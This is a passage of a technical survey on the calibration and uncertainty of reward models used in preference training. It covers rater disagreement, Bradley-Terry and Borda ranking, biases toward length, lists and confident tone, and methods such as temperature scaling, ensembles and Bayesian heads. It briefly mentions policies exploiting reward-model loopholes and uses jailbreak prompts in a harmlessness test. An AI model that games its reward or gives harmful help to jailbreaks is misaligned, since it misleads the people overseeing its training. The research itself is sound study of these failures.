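A prediction of 59% makes people seem almost undecided between A and B, even though nearly everyone has a firm view. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two situations. If each rater chooses their preferred answer 95% of the time and their two choices are independent, those choices will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), while choices by two randomly drawn raters will agree only 51.6% of the time. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair does not contain this information. *PEBS* (2026) similarly argues that when raters use a rating scale differently,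 pooling their labels without recording who gave them produces a model of an average rater who matches no individual.

A model that gives response A a 59% chance of being preferred is at least not confident. A model fitted to the majority votes of 101 raters would give A about 97%, even though 40% of people firmly prefer the other response.

Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models were about as decisive on pairs that strongly divide raters as on other pairs. They also tested whether a small score gap could identify these divisive pairs. They used the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly drawn divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly drawn pair on which raters agree. Guessing would give 0.5. For reward models with a single score per response, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, so divisive pairs had, if anything, slightly larger gaps. A language model acting as a judge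 was no better, picking a winner in 74% of the divisive pairs in the MultiPref dataset and in 73% of those on which raters agreed.

One reason may be that reward models give weight to features that people disagree about. In the samples Zhang and colleagues examined, response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. If longer responses usually won in the training data, a reward model could score the longer response much higher even though people's tastes differ.

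*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of responses to 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5. For ten pairs of responses per prompt, 25 people also stated which response they preferred and how strongly. The paper then compared the average ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The correlation was much lower among responses of similar quality and among those on which raters disagreed most.

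Part of that drop occurs because there is little variation for any score to match when average ratings are nearly equal, and because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the raters disagree. The groups with the most disagreement are also small, each containing between 15 and 120 of the 750 responses. A correlation does not show whether a predicted probability is right, so it cannot establish Jiang and colleagues' claim that the reward models are less well calibrated on these responses. The human votes are more informative. Raters often disagreed about which response in a pair was better, so on prompts like these one person's choice is a poor predictor of another's.

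### What Bradley-Terry scores measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and the day of the week. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses, regardless of how strongly anyone prefers the winner.

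Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Some users need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most users are better off and would rather read something else. Suppose that 80% belong to the better-off group, that the information costs each of them 1 unit of benefit, and that it brings each low-income student 20. The average benefit is

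0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of comparisons favour the response that leaves it out, and a reward model fitted to them will give that response an 80% chance of being preferred. The probability is correct, and the mistake is to treat the score as a measure of benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Average benefit is not always the better guide, however, because it gives great weight to the few people with the most extreme preferences.

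Borda count can also rank a pair against the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these frequencies gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of raters prefer A. Replacing C with 18 equally good responses raises that figure to 95%. This happens even when all raters label honestly and the data are unlimited, because the model gives B a single score, and a score high enough to fit B's wins over the other responses is far too high to fit its comparisons with A.

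Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and a model fitted to A and B alone would correctly predict 60%. In such data, the effect can arise only indirectly, because the model has to score similar responses to many prompts using the same features.

In Anthropic's public dataset of real comparisons, some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The reward model receives only the text, so the criterion behind each label is hidden from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. However, training only on harmlessness labels is not a solution on its own,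 because the resulting model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

#### When the closest outcome wins

The Bradley-Terry loss can distort probabilities that were initially accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a small language model that reads about a robot arm pushing a cube and gives probabilities for 12 possible outcomes. They simulated every situation with 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error to get the true frequencies, and the model was accurate after learning them. They then trained it further on truthful comparisons, in which a judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had actually happened.

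In the main runs, the share of probability on outcomes that never occurred in the given situation rose from 0.8% to about 39% in one run and 43% in the other. This happened because an outcome can win comparisons without ever occurring. Suppose the cube lands on the left in half of cases and on the right in the other half, but never in the middle. The middle is closer to the cube than the right is when the cube lands on the left, and closer than the left is when it lands on the right. Each of the three positions therefore wins half its comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives each a probability of one third.

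Shi and colleagues calculated the best possible fit before training and found that it would put 37.9% of the probability on outcomes that never occur, close to what they later observed. When they trained the same starting model on the same comparisons with a loss that took the judge's rule into account, the misplaced probability stayed below 1%, so the fault lay with the loss rather than the comparisons. Their work also shows a limit of the Borda result, which assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up. Their pairs consisted mostly of outcomes to which the model assigned high probability, and the order of the fitted scores differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations.

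How much harm this does depends on how the probabilities are used. The robot was supposed to hold back when the predicted risk of an accident exceeded a fixed threshold. After the Bradley-Terry training, it held back wrongly in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed most of the increase, but required knowing the true frequencies. The experiment covers only one model, one judge and one simulated task. It also concerns the probabilities of events, whereas a reward model's loss is meant to fit the probabilities of comparisons. The danger for reward models is that people read their scores as something else, such as the probability that an answer is true.

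### Length, style and a confident tone

Reward models also learn to reward features that often accompany good responses but don't make them good. The last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features, so such a feature can add a similar amount to the score of any response that has it, whether the response is good or bad. Suppose a correct but hesitant answer should score 1 point higher than a wrong but confident one, and the confident tone adds 3 points. The wrong answer then scores 2 points higher, and the reward model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred.

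*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these features to the training data of four reward models by examining 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Taken alone, a 54.4% preference would justify a score gap of only 0.18.

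Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how much weight reward models gave to length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature became stronger and the rest changed as little as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for lists but above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Across the features, the strength of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

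Bharadwaj and colleagues call the rate of disagreement "miscalibration", but this rate counts wrong rankings and doesn't account for how confident the model was. A majority of three raters is also an unreliable standard. If 60% of people prefer a response, most of a random group of three will prefer the other one 35% of the time. This kind of noise cannot easily explain disagreement rates above 50%, because random guessing would produce a rate of only 50%.

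*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent reward models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. To test the effect of length, it compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with two versions of the correct solutions, averaging about 170 and 480 words. A model unaffected by length would rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often in both versions. The older model did so much more often when the correct solution was long, while several newer models did so less often. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to counter a preference for length, but they overcorrected, so a concise wrong answer could rank above a long correct one.

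In the test most relevant to the election question, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without these words than with them. When only the correct answer contained them, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Leng and colleagues had reported a similar bias against expressed uncertainty in 2025.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. They averaged a model's internal state over responses with a feature, subtracted the average over matched responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to obtain a direction p. Just before the last layer computes the score, the method replaces the internal state h with

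h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. If the last layer multiplies h by weights w, the score falls by (p · h)(w · p), the amount this direction had contributed.

| Feature | Finding before the intervention | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long correct solutions; several newer ones penalised them | Much smaller difference between short and long versions |
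| Hedging | All five models favoured plainly stated wrong answers over hedged ones | Smaller penalty for hedging in all five |
| Position in a list of options | Differences of 2–28% between positions | Smaller differences in three models |
| Agreement with the user | The models accepted a wrong suggestion in 24–63% of cases, on questions they otherwise got right | Less agreement with wrong suggestions only at a cost, such as less agreement with correct ones |
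| Resemblance to a particular language model's style | Correlation with the score of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2–0.4 for some language models | Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant to the method |

The method is limited for agreement because removing a single direction lowers the score for agreeing with the user whether the user is right or wrong, and agreement deserves a reward only when the user is right. Complete removal can go too far even for hedging. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version scored highest. With α = 1, the correlation between the highest-scoring confidence level and the correctness of the model's choice rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. In the second model, the direction probably also carried useful information.

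The intervention had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the statistical test could only rule out a loss of more than five points. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

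Most of these tests record only which response scored higher, not by how much, but RewardBench 2 provides some indirect evidence about confidence. On that benchmark, the interventions generally narrowed the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses but hardly changed accuracy. This suggests that the surface features had contributed more to the size of the gaps than to correct ranking.

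### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model returns a score for any text, even text unlike its training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, studied how accuracy and calibration change as that difference grows. They tested an early reward model, trained on comparisons between English summaries, by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

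| Translated part | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, and they made the model more overconfident. The machine translation may have caused some of the fall in accuracy by blurring differences between the summaries.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly replaced, inserted or deleted a growing share of the words in the responses. With moderate changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With extreme changes, confidence also fell, and calibration became better than on the original texts. This improvement offers only limited reassurance, because a nearly random string of words has no clear quality to judge, which makes a prediction close to 50% easy to get right. The most overconfident errors occurred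 on text that still looked fairly normal.

The false answer about the election fits this pattern. It is fluent, detailed and on topic, so it resembles a good response in almost every way except accuracy. Training a policy on the reward model's scores can produce more responses of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses. Stronger optimisation can widen the gap, because the policy may learn styles or loopholes that were rare in the labelled data.

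### Which causes more data would cure

More training comparisons help reward models most with polished but flawed answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They treated the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They then tested the models on pairs in which the rejected response contained factual errors, missed the point or was incomplete. The loss on these pairs fell steadily with more data at every model size.

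The models also came to rely less on length during training. Early on, they ranked 82% of validation pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant on the pairs with longer chosen answers and kept rising on the others. Because most chosen answers were longer, length was an easy rule to learn, and the models needed many more examples to learn when it fails.

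On tests of subjective preference, labelled by chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4, more data did not improve results, and the loss sometimes rose. One possible reason is that the score gaps kept growing on pairs people disagree about, and log loss penalises confident errors heavily. But when Wang and colleagues refitted the scale of the gaps and controlled for style, more data still did not help. They suspect that the forum's voters and the tests' raters want different things. For instance, the reward models increasingly favoured concise answers, while some of the tests reward longer ones.

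The type of data therefore matters as much as the amount. More judgments of the same pair would show whether a choice was typical. New pairs with one label each would show this only if they resembled the old ones. In the two-group example, a million more anonymous labels would make the estimate of 59% more precise, but it would still be wrong for both groups. Separating the groups requires knowing who gave each label, or something else that predicts the choice.

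When the loss function causes the error, more comparisons do not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited comparisons. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the misplaced probability was already 33% with 16 comparisons per situation, and raising the number from 64 to 1,024 barely changed it.

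Training on data that separate surface features from quality can reduce a reward model's reliance on those features. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature always lost, and the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Such training can also overcorrect. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased towards short responses because their training data had been selected against length.

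Reducing errors on unfamiliar responses requires new data from the kind of text that the reward model will score next. Bai and colleagues updated their policies about once a week, collected fresh comparisons of the policies' responses and retrained the reward models on them. Each new policy can still produce responses that the existing labels do not cover.

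## Methods for estimating and correcting a reward model's uncertainty

New comparisons take time and money, so developers also try to get better probabilities from the labels and reward models they already have. They can rescale a finished model's predictions, train on labels that record disagreement, or build a model that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty. Most of these methods change a model's confidence in its rankings, but few can identify which confident rankings are wrong.

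### Rescaling probabilities after training

Temperature scaling starts from a trained reward model and a set of labelled pairs that were not in its training data. It divides every score gap by the same positive number T, the temperature:

P(A beats B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T)

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled pairs. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves every probability away from 50%.

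In the earlier example of 100 pairs, people agreed with the model's 90% predictions only 80% of the time, while its 60% predictions were accurate. The best temperature is about 1.55, which changes the two predictions to 80% and 56% and lowers the ECE from 0.06 to about 0.02. Only the 90% predictions needed correcting, but a single temperature changes the 60% predictions too. The model still ranks 28 pairs wrongly, because dividing a gap by a positive number cannot change its sign.

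Dividing all rewards by T makes a wrong ranking less confident. If T is 4, a mistaken gap of 4 shrinks to 1, the probability given to the wrong ranking drops from 98% to 73%, and the loss drops from 4.02 to 1.31. A correct gap of 4 shrinks just as much. In policy training, the division has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by T, so the policy stays closer to the reference model on every prompt. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, a mistaken gap of 1 still makes the wrong response e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the right one under the optimal policy. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several responses will pick the same one as before.

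*Judging with Confidence* tests temperature scaling on autoraters, language models that judge pairs of responses. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, scaling lowered the ECE from 0.129 to 0.083 and left agreement with the majority vote at 80.7%. No other method in the comparison gave this judge a lower ECE, although the paper describes its own training methods as better than the alternatives on all metrics.

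Histogram binning is more flexible. It sorts labelled pairs into bins by predicted probability, then replaces each prediction with the share of pairs in that bin where people chose the first response. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to two public reward models in *How Humans Help LLMs* because their study of annotators needed realistic preference probabilities. They fitted 30 bins on half of each dataset, with roughly 1,300 pairs in each bin, and the corrected predictions were closer to the observed frequencies on the other half. With that many pairs per bin, chance shifted the observed share by little more than one percentage point. If only 500 pairs were spread across the 30 bins, the typical error would be about 12 points.

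Binning can reverse a ranking, but normally only a close one. If people chose the first response in 48% of the pairs for which the model predicted 53%, every ranking in that bin flips. A confident ranking would flip only if the model were wrong more often than right at that level of confidence. The corrected probabilities may also not match any set of scores, which is a problem for policy training. Suppose binning assigns a 60% preference probability to a score gap of 1 and 90% to a gap of 2. If A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, binning gives A a 90% chance of beating C, but Bradley-Terry scores that fit the two 60% predictions imply 69%.

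Temperature scaling and binning use only the score gap, so they assign the same corrected probability to the false answer about the US election as to a correct answer with an equally large lead.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use the word "calibration" for a different repair, one that does change rankings. They found that reward models overrate the responses of certain language models, compared with those models' Elo ratings from votes on the public site Chatbot Arena. The overrated models had all been through preference training. From the Elo ratings, Zhu and colleagues calculated how often an overrated model should beat a reference model. They then looked for a constant Δ that made the reward model's average prediction match that rate:

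average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

Here s_O and s_R are the scores of the overrated model's response and the reference model's response to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues relabelled the pairs using the shifted scores and trained the reward model further on the new labels. A Skywork reward model's average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after the same training without the shift. The accuracy of the reward model with the smallest initial bias fell from 66.3% to 66.0%.

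The shift matches a single average win rate. It lowers the scores of all the overrated model's responses by the same amount, including responses that were already scored accurately, and it does not ensure that predictions of 80% come true 80% of the time.

### Training on the share of raters

Rescaling cannot recover disagreement that the labels never recorded. Where several people have judged a pair, developers can train on the share s who chose the first response, using the loss

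−s log σ(gap) − (1 − s) log σ(−gap)

As with other soft labels, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals s. Label smoothing, by contrast, softens the labels by the same amount for every pair, however much the raters agree. A small group of raters gives only a rough estimate of the share. If 70% of people prefer a response, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous, one way or the other, about a quarter of the time.

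Collecting ten votes on one pair also means forgoing votes on nine others. *Judging with Confidence* compares two ways of spending 50,000 votes on training an autorater that writes out its probability as text. In supervised training, the autorater learned to write the observed share for 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. In reinforcement learning, it saw 50,000 prompts with one vote each and received the reward

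1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability it wrote and y is 1 or 0, depending on the vote. This is one minus the Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when p equals the true share, even though each vote is all or nothing.

| Gemma-2-9B as the judge | Agreement with the majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
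| Ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| One vote on each of 50,000 prompts | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

Unlike temperature scaling, both kinds of training improved the rankings. Training on one vote per prompt gave better results, which the paper attributes to the greater variety of prompts. But the training method changed along with the data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A reward based on log loss, which penalises confident errors far more heavily than the Brier reward, did worse, with 85.5% agreement and an ECE of 0.114. The paper attributes this to the large penalties, which can make training unstable.

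The votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, answering as randomly chosen personas. The autoraters therefore learned how one model's answers vary, and human opinion may vary differently. The paper also includes a test with labels from three human experts per pair. The autorater trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. The test did not measure whether the autorater's probabilities matched the experts' votes.

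### Sets of reward functions that vote

Even when a reward model's probabilities are accurate, the policy still maximises a single reward, and the optimal policy may then almost never give the answer that a large minority prefers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward functions. When two responses are compared, the set's prediction for each is the total weight of the functions that score it higher, regardless of the size of the gap.

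If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, a reward function that ranks A higher, with a weight of 0.6, and one that ranks B higher, with a weight of 0.4, match this share exactly. A developer can train a separate policy on each function and show users both answers, let users choose a policy, or select a policy at random in proportion to the weights.

Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward functions ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between its prediction and the share of raters who prefer one response to the other is at most ε. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because errors in opposite directions on different pairs cannot cancel out.

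The set of reward functions can be fairly small. Suppose it contains k functions, each reproducing the choices of one randomly picked rater. If a share q of all raters prefers a response, the expected squared error is q(1 − q)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions are enough to keep the expected squared error within ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε is always sufficient. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with exactly known shares.

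In practice, they build the set one model at a time. They train a reward model on the rater shares, calculate the remaining error on each pair, train the next model on those errors, and refit all the weights. They trained eight models based on Llama-3-8B this way on each of four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores in place of human raters. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

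The single function is a weak baseline in that comparison because it has to give all its weight to one response. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, its squared error is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicted 60% would have no error on that pair, but the comparison doesn't include such a model. The experiment supports using several functions to preserve different tastes, but it does not show that they predict rater shares better than one well-trained reward model.

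The functions also need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose raters split evenly between a long and a short answer on each of two prompts. The same half might prefer the long answer both times, or people's choices on the two prompts might be unrelated. The share of raters preferring each answer would be the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to find a set of functions that fits the data.

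Such a set could include a function that ranks responses in a way almost no one would. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when raters often disagree. A function counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with a random rater exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. With a multiple of three, the threshold is above 100%, so no function is excluded.

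### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian heads

Rater shares describe aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers check how much a response's score changes between several models that fit the training data about equally well. An ensemble of K reward models gives a response K scores, r_1 to r_K. Their mean serves as the reward, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

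mean = (1/K) Σ r_k

spread = √( Σ (r_k − mean)² / (K − 1) )

Training many complete reward models is expensive, so most versions share one language model. *RewardUQ* compares four designs.

| Design | Where the different scores come from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks, each with its own random starting point, which read the same fixed internal representation of a response |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small trainable additions (LoRA adapters) to the language model's layers |
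| Dropout | 20 random patterns that each switch off part of a DPO-trained model's internal state before it computes the implicit reward |
| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over the weights of the last layer, from which a formula gives the spread directly |

The Bayesian head computes the score as θ · z, where z is the vector that represents the prompt and response, and θ contains the weights. Training gives the most probable weights, and the spread is

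√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z_c − z_r)(z_c − z_r)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, z_c and z_r represent the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior towards small weights. If many training pairs differ in length, H is large in that direction and the spread is small. If very few pairs differ in how openly the writer admits ignorance, a response that openly admits ignorance gets a large spread, provided z encodes this feature.

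This version of H contains no labels, so the spread would be the same even if half the raters had contradicted the other half. The full formula weights each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. RewardUQ follows earlier work in omitting these weights to save computation. Because the weights never exceed ¼, omitting them cuts the spread by at least half wherever the data contribute more to H than λ does.

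The spread of an ensemble's scores can overstate its uncertainty, because Bradley-Terry training does not fix the overall level of the scores. One member might score two answers at 3.2 and 2.2, and another at 103.2 and 102.2. Both members give the same preference probability, but the sample standard deviation of each answer's score is about 71. RewardUQ penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps scores centred on zero. Another option is to measure how much the members' preference probabilities vary, since these depend only on the difference between the two scores.

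Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured disagreement this way in an early test. They used an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should label next (active learning). One version chose the pairs on which the members' probabilities varied most, and another picked a member at random and chose the data point to which it gave the highest reward. They found no significant improvement from active learning. They also tested the ensemble on artificial data whose aleatoric uncertainty they knew exactly. The correlation was weak even in the best case, which they consider the likely reason active learning failed to help.

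### How RewardUQ compares the estimates

RewardUQ gives each score an interval, the score plus or minus a constant times its spread. It counts a ranking as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Suppose the warm answer about the presentation scores 3.2 and the blunt one 2.2, each plus or minus 0.3. The intervals run from 2.9 to 3.5 and from 1.9 to 2.5, so the ranking is confident. The smallest plausible gap between the scores is 0.4 and the largest is 1.6, so the probability that people prefer the warm answer is between 60% and 83%. If each score were plus or minus 0.6, that range would be 45% to 90%, and the ranking would not be confident because the intervals would overlap.

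Confidence in this sense differs from a high predicted probability. A reward gap of 0.1 implies only a 52% preference, but the ranking is confident if the intervals around both rewards are tiny. If the intervals are plus or minus 2.5, they overlap even at a gap of 4, so the ranking is not confident despite an implied preference of 98%.

Combining confidence with correctness gives four rates, shown here for an invented model:

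| | Intervals do not overlap | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking agrees with the label | Confident true: 50% | Unconfident true: 30% |
| Ranking contradicts the label | Confident false: 5% | Unconfident false: 15% |

A ranking score then rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident errors:

CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

CT and CF are the confident true and confident false rates, and w is accuracy. α determines how much accuracy counts, and RewardUQ sets it to 0.2. The invented model scores 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.46. At this accuracy, one confident error cancels out about 2.3 confident correct rankings.

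The score still depends heavily on accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy and zero-width intervals, and so confident in every ranking, would get 0.40. With 90% accuracy it would get 0.62, higher than the invented model, even though its intervals contain no information about which rankings are wrong.

RewardUQ used general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Dropout and ensembles of adapters needed too much compute to test on models above 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000). RewardUQ selected settings on UltraFeedback, keeping only those with an expected calibration error of at most 0.05, and tested the final models on RewardBench.

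No design was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Designs that read a fixed representation did much better with a Skywork model than with a general-purpose one, because they cannot improve that representation. Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the confident true rate, so part of its advantage comes from better rankings.

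Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which RewardUQ attributes to greater overconfidence in the larger models. Its evidence for this is mixed. The confident false rate fell with size, though more slowly than the confident true rate rose, and in the reliability diagrams the smaller models were slightly overconfident when they gave high probabilities. The scoring formula may also contribute, because the same confident false rate lowers the score more at higher accuracy. A rate of 5% subtracts 0.10 from the score at 60% accuracy and 0.14 at 80%.

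RewardUQ also checks the calibration of the intervals' probability bounds, but the calibration error is zero whenever the observed frequency falls within them, so very wide intervals pass easily. It does not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies, for example when developers penalise uncertain rewards during training.

### Why ensemble members can agree on the same error

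An ensemble's spread reveals only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose five members score the false answer about the US election 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 points above the honest one. The mean lead of 4.0 corresponds to 98% confidence in the false answer, and the spread of only 0.16 indicates almost no uncertainty.

This can easily happen because the members usually start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. If annotators tend to choose responses with lists, as in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, every member may learn to favour lists. Some ensembles train each member on a different random sample of the pairs, but each sample contains roughly the same preference.

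A short calculation shows how misleading the spread can become. Suppose each member's error on a score gap has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then the error of the ensemble's mean has variance

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

while the squared spread is, on average, s²(1 − ρ). With 20 members and independent errors, the spread is about s and the typical error of the mean only 0.22s, so the spread is more than large enough as a warning. With a correlation of 0.8, the spread falls to 0.45s and the typical error rises to 0.90s. The ensemble now looks more certain and is four times less accurate. Adding members hardly helps, because the term s²ρ does not depend on K.

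Even reward models from different developers can make the same error. An ensemble of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested would have given little warning of their bias against hedged answers. RewardUQ counts confident errors but does not measure how many of them every member of an ensemble makes.

### Models that output a distribution over rewards

A single model can also be trained to output a range of possible rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance and treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution. The uncertainty moves the predicted preference towards 50%. If two responses have mean rewards 4 points apart and each reward has a standard deviation of 2, the probability of preferring the response with the higher mean is about 88%, compared with 98% if both rewards were fixed at their means.

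However, a gap of 2 with no variation also gives 88%. Labels for one pair cannot distinguish a large but uncertain difference in quality from a small and certain one. Telling them apart requires comparing many pairs, and works only if the model's assumptions about the variation are right.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place the distribution on the preference probability itself. Their model gives each response a quality score u and an evidence score s. The input can include example pairs that illustrate what the user prefers. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the model predicts a Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1, with

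mean μ = σ(u_c − u_r)

concentration τ = softplus(s_c) + softplus(s_r) + 1

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) keeps the evidence positive. The standard deviation of this distribution is √(μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)). With a mean of 80%, it is 18 percentage points when τ is 4 and 4 points when τ is 99. The model can thus distinguish a well-supported 80% from a guess, which an ordinary score gap cannot.

The training loss includes a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, with a weight of λ/N when there are N example pairs. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at

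μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), τ = 2 + N/λ

so neither confidence nor concentration can grow without limit. With λ set to 1, the optimal prediction for the chosen response is 67% with one example and 94% with 16. These limits depend on the developer's choice of λ and the number of examples, not on how many people would agree about the pair. A model trained on many pairs can still learn which kinds of response are contested, but the formula alone does not guarantee that its concentration is right. Hong and colleagues report that their model had a lower calibration error than a language model acting as a judge on preferences about moral dilemmas.

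Ordinal reward models use a fixed scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a language model reads a prompt and one response, and the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become a distribution over ratings. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

P(A beats B) = Σ_i P(A gets i) · P(B gets less than i)

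Suppose raters disagree about response A, which gets an 8 with 60% probability and a 3 with 40%, while response B always gets a 6. Both average 6, but A beats B 60% of the time. The distribution of ratings preserves this disagreement, which a single score would hide. However, the paper uses the average rating as the reward, so A and B are tied.

The formula also counts actual ties as wins for neither response. If two responses are each equally likely to receive any of the nine ratings, each beats the other with a probability of 44%, and they tie with a probability of 11%. These win probabilities therefore cannot be used directly as calibrated probabilities when people have to choose one of the two.

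A second training method adds labels that describe each response as bad, normal or good, and steers the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.7% for the baseline Qwen-2.5-32B, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% for the ordinal model with quality labels. These figures compare the model's confidence in its predicted quality tier with how often that tier is correct, so they are not comparable with errors for pairwise choices. The model with the lowest ECE had an advantage on this test because it was also trained on labels for the same three tiers.

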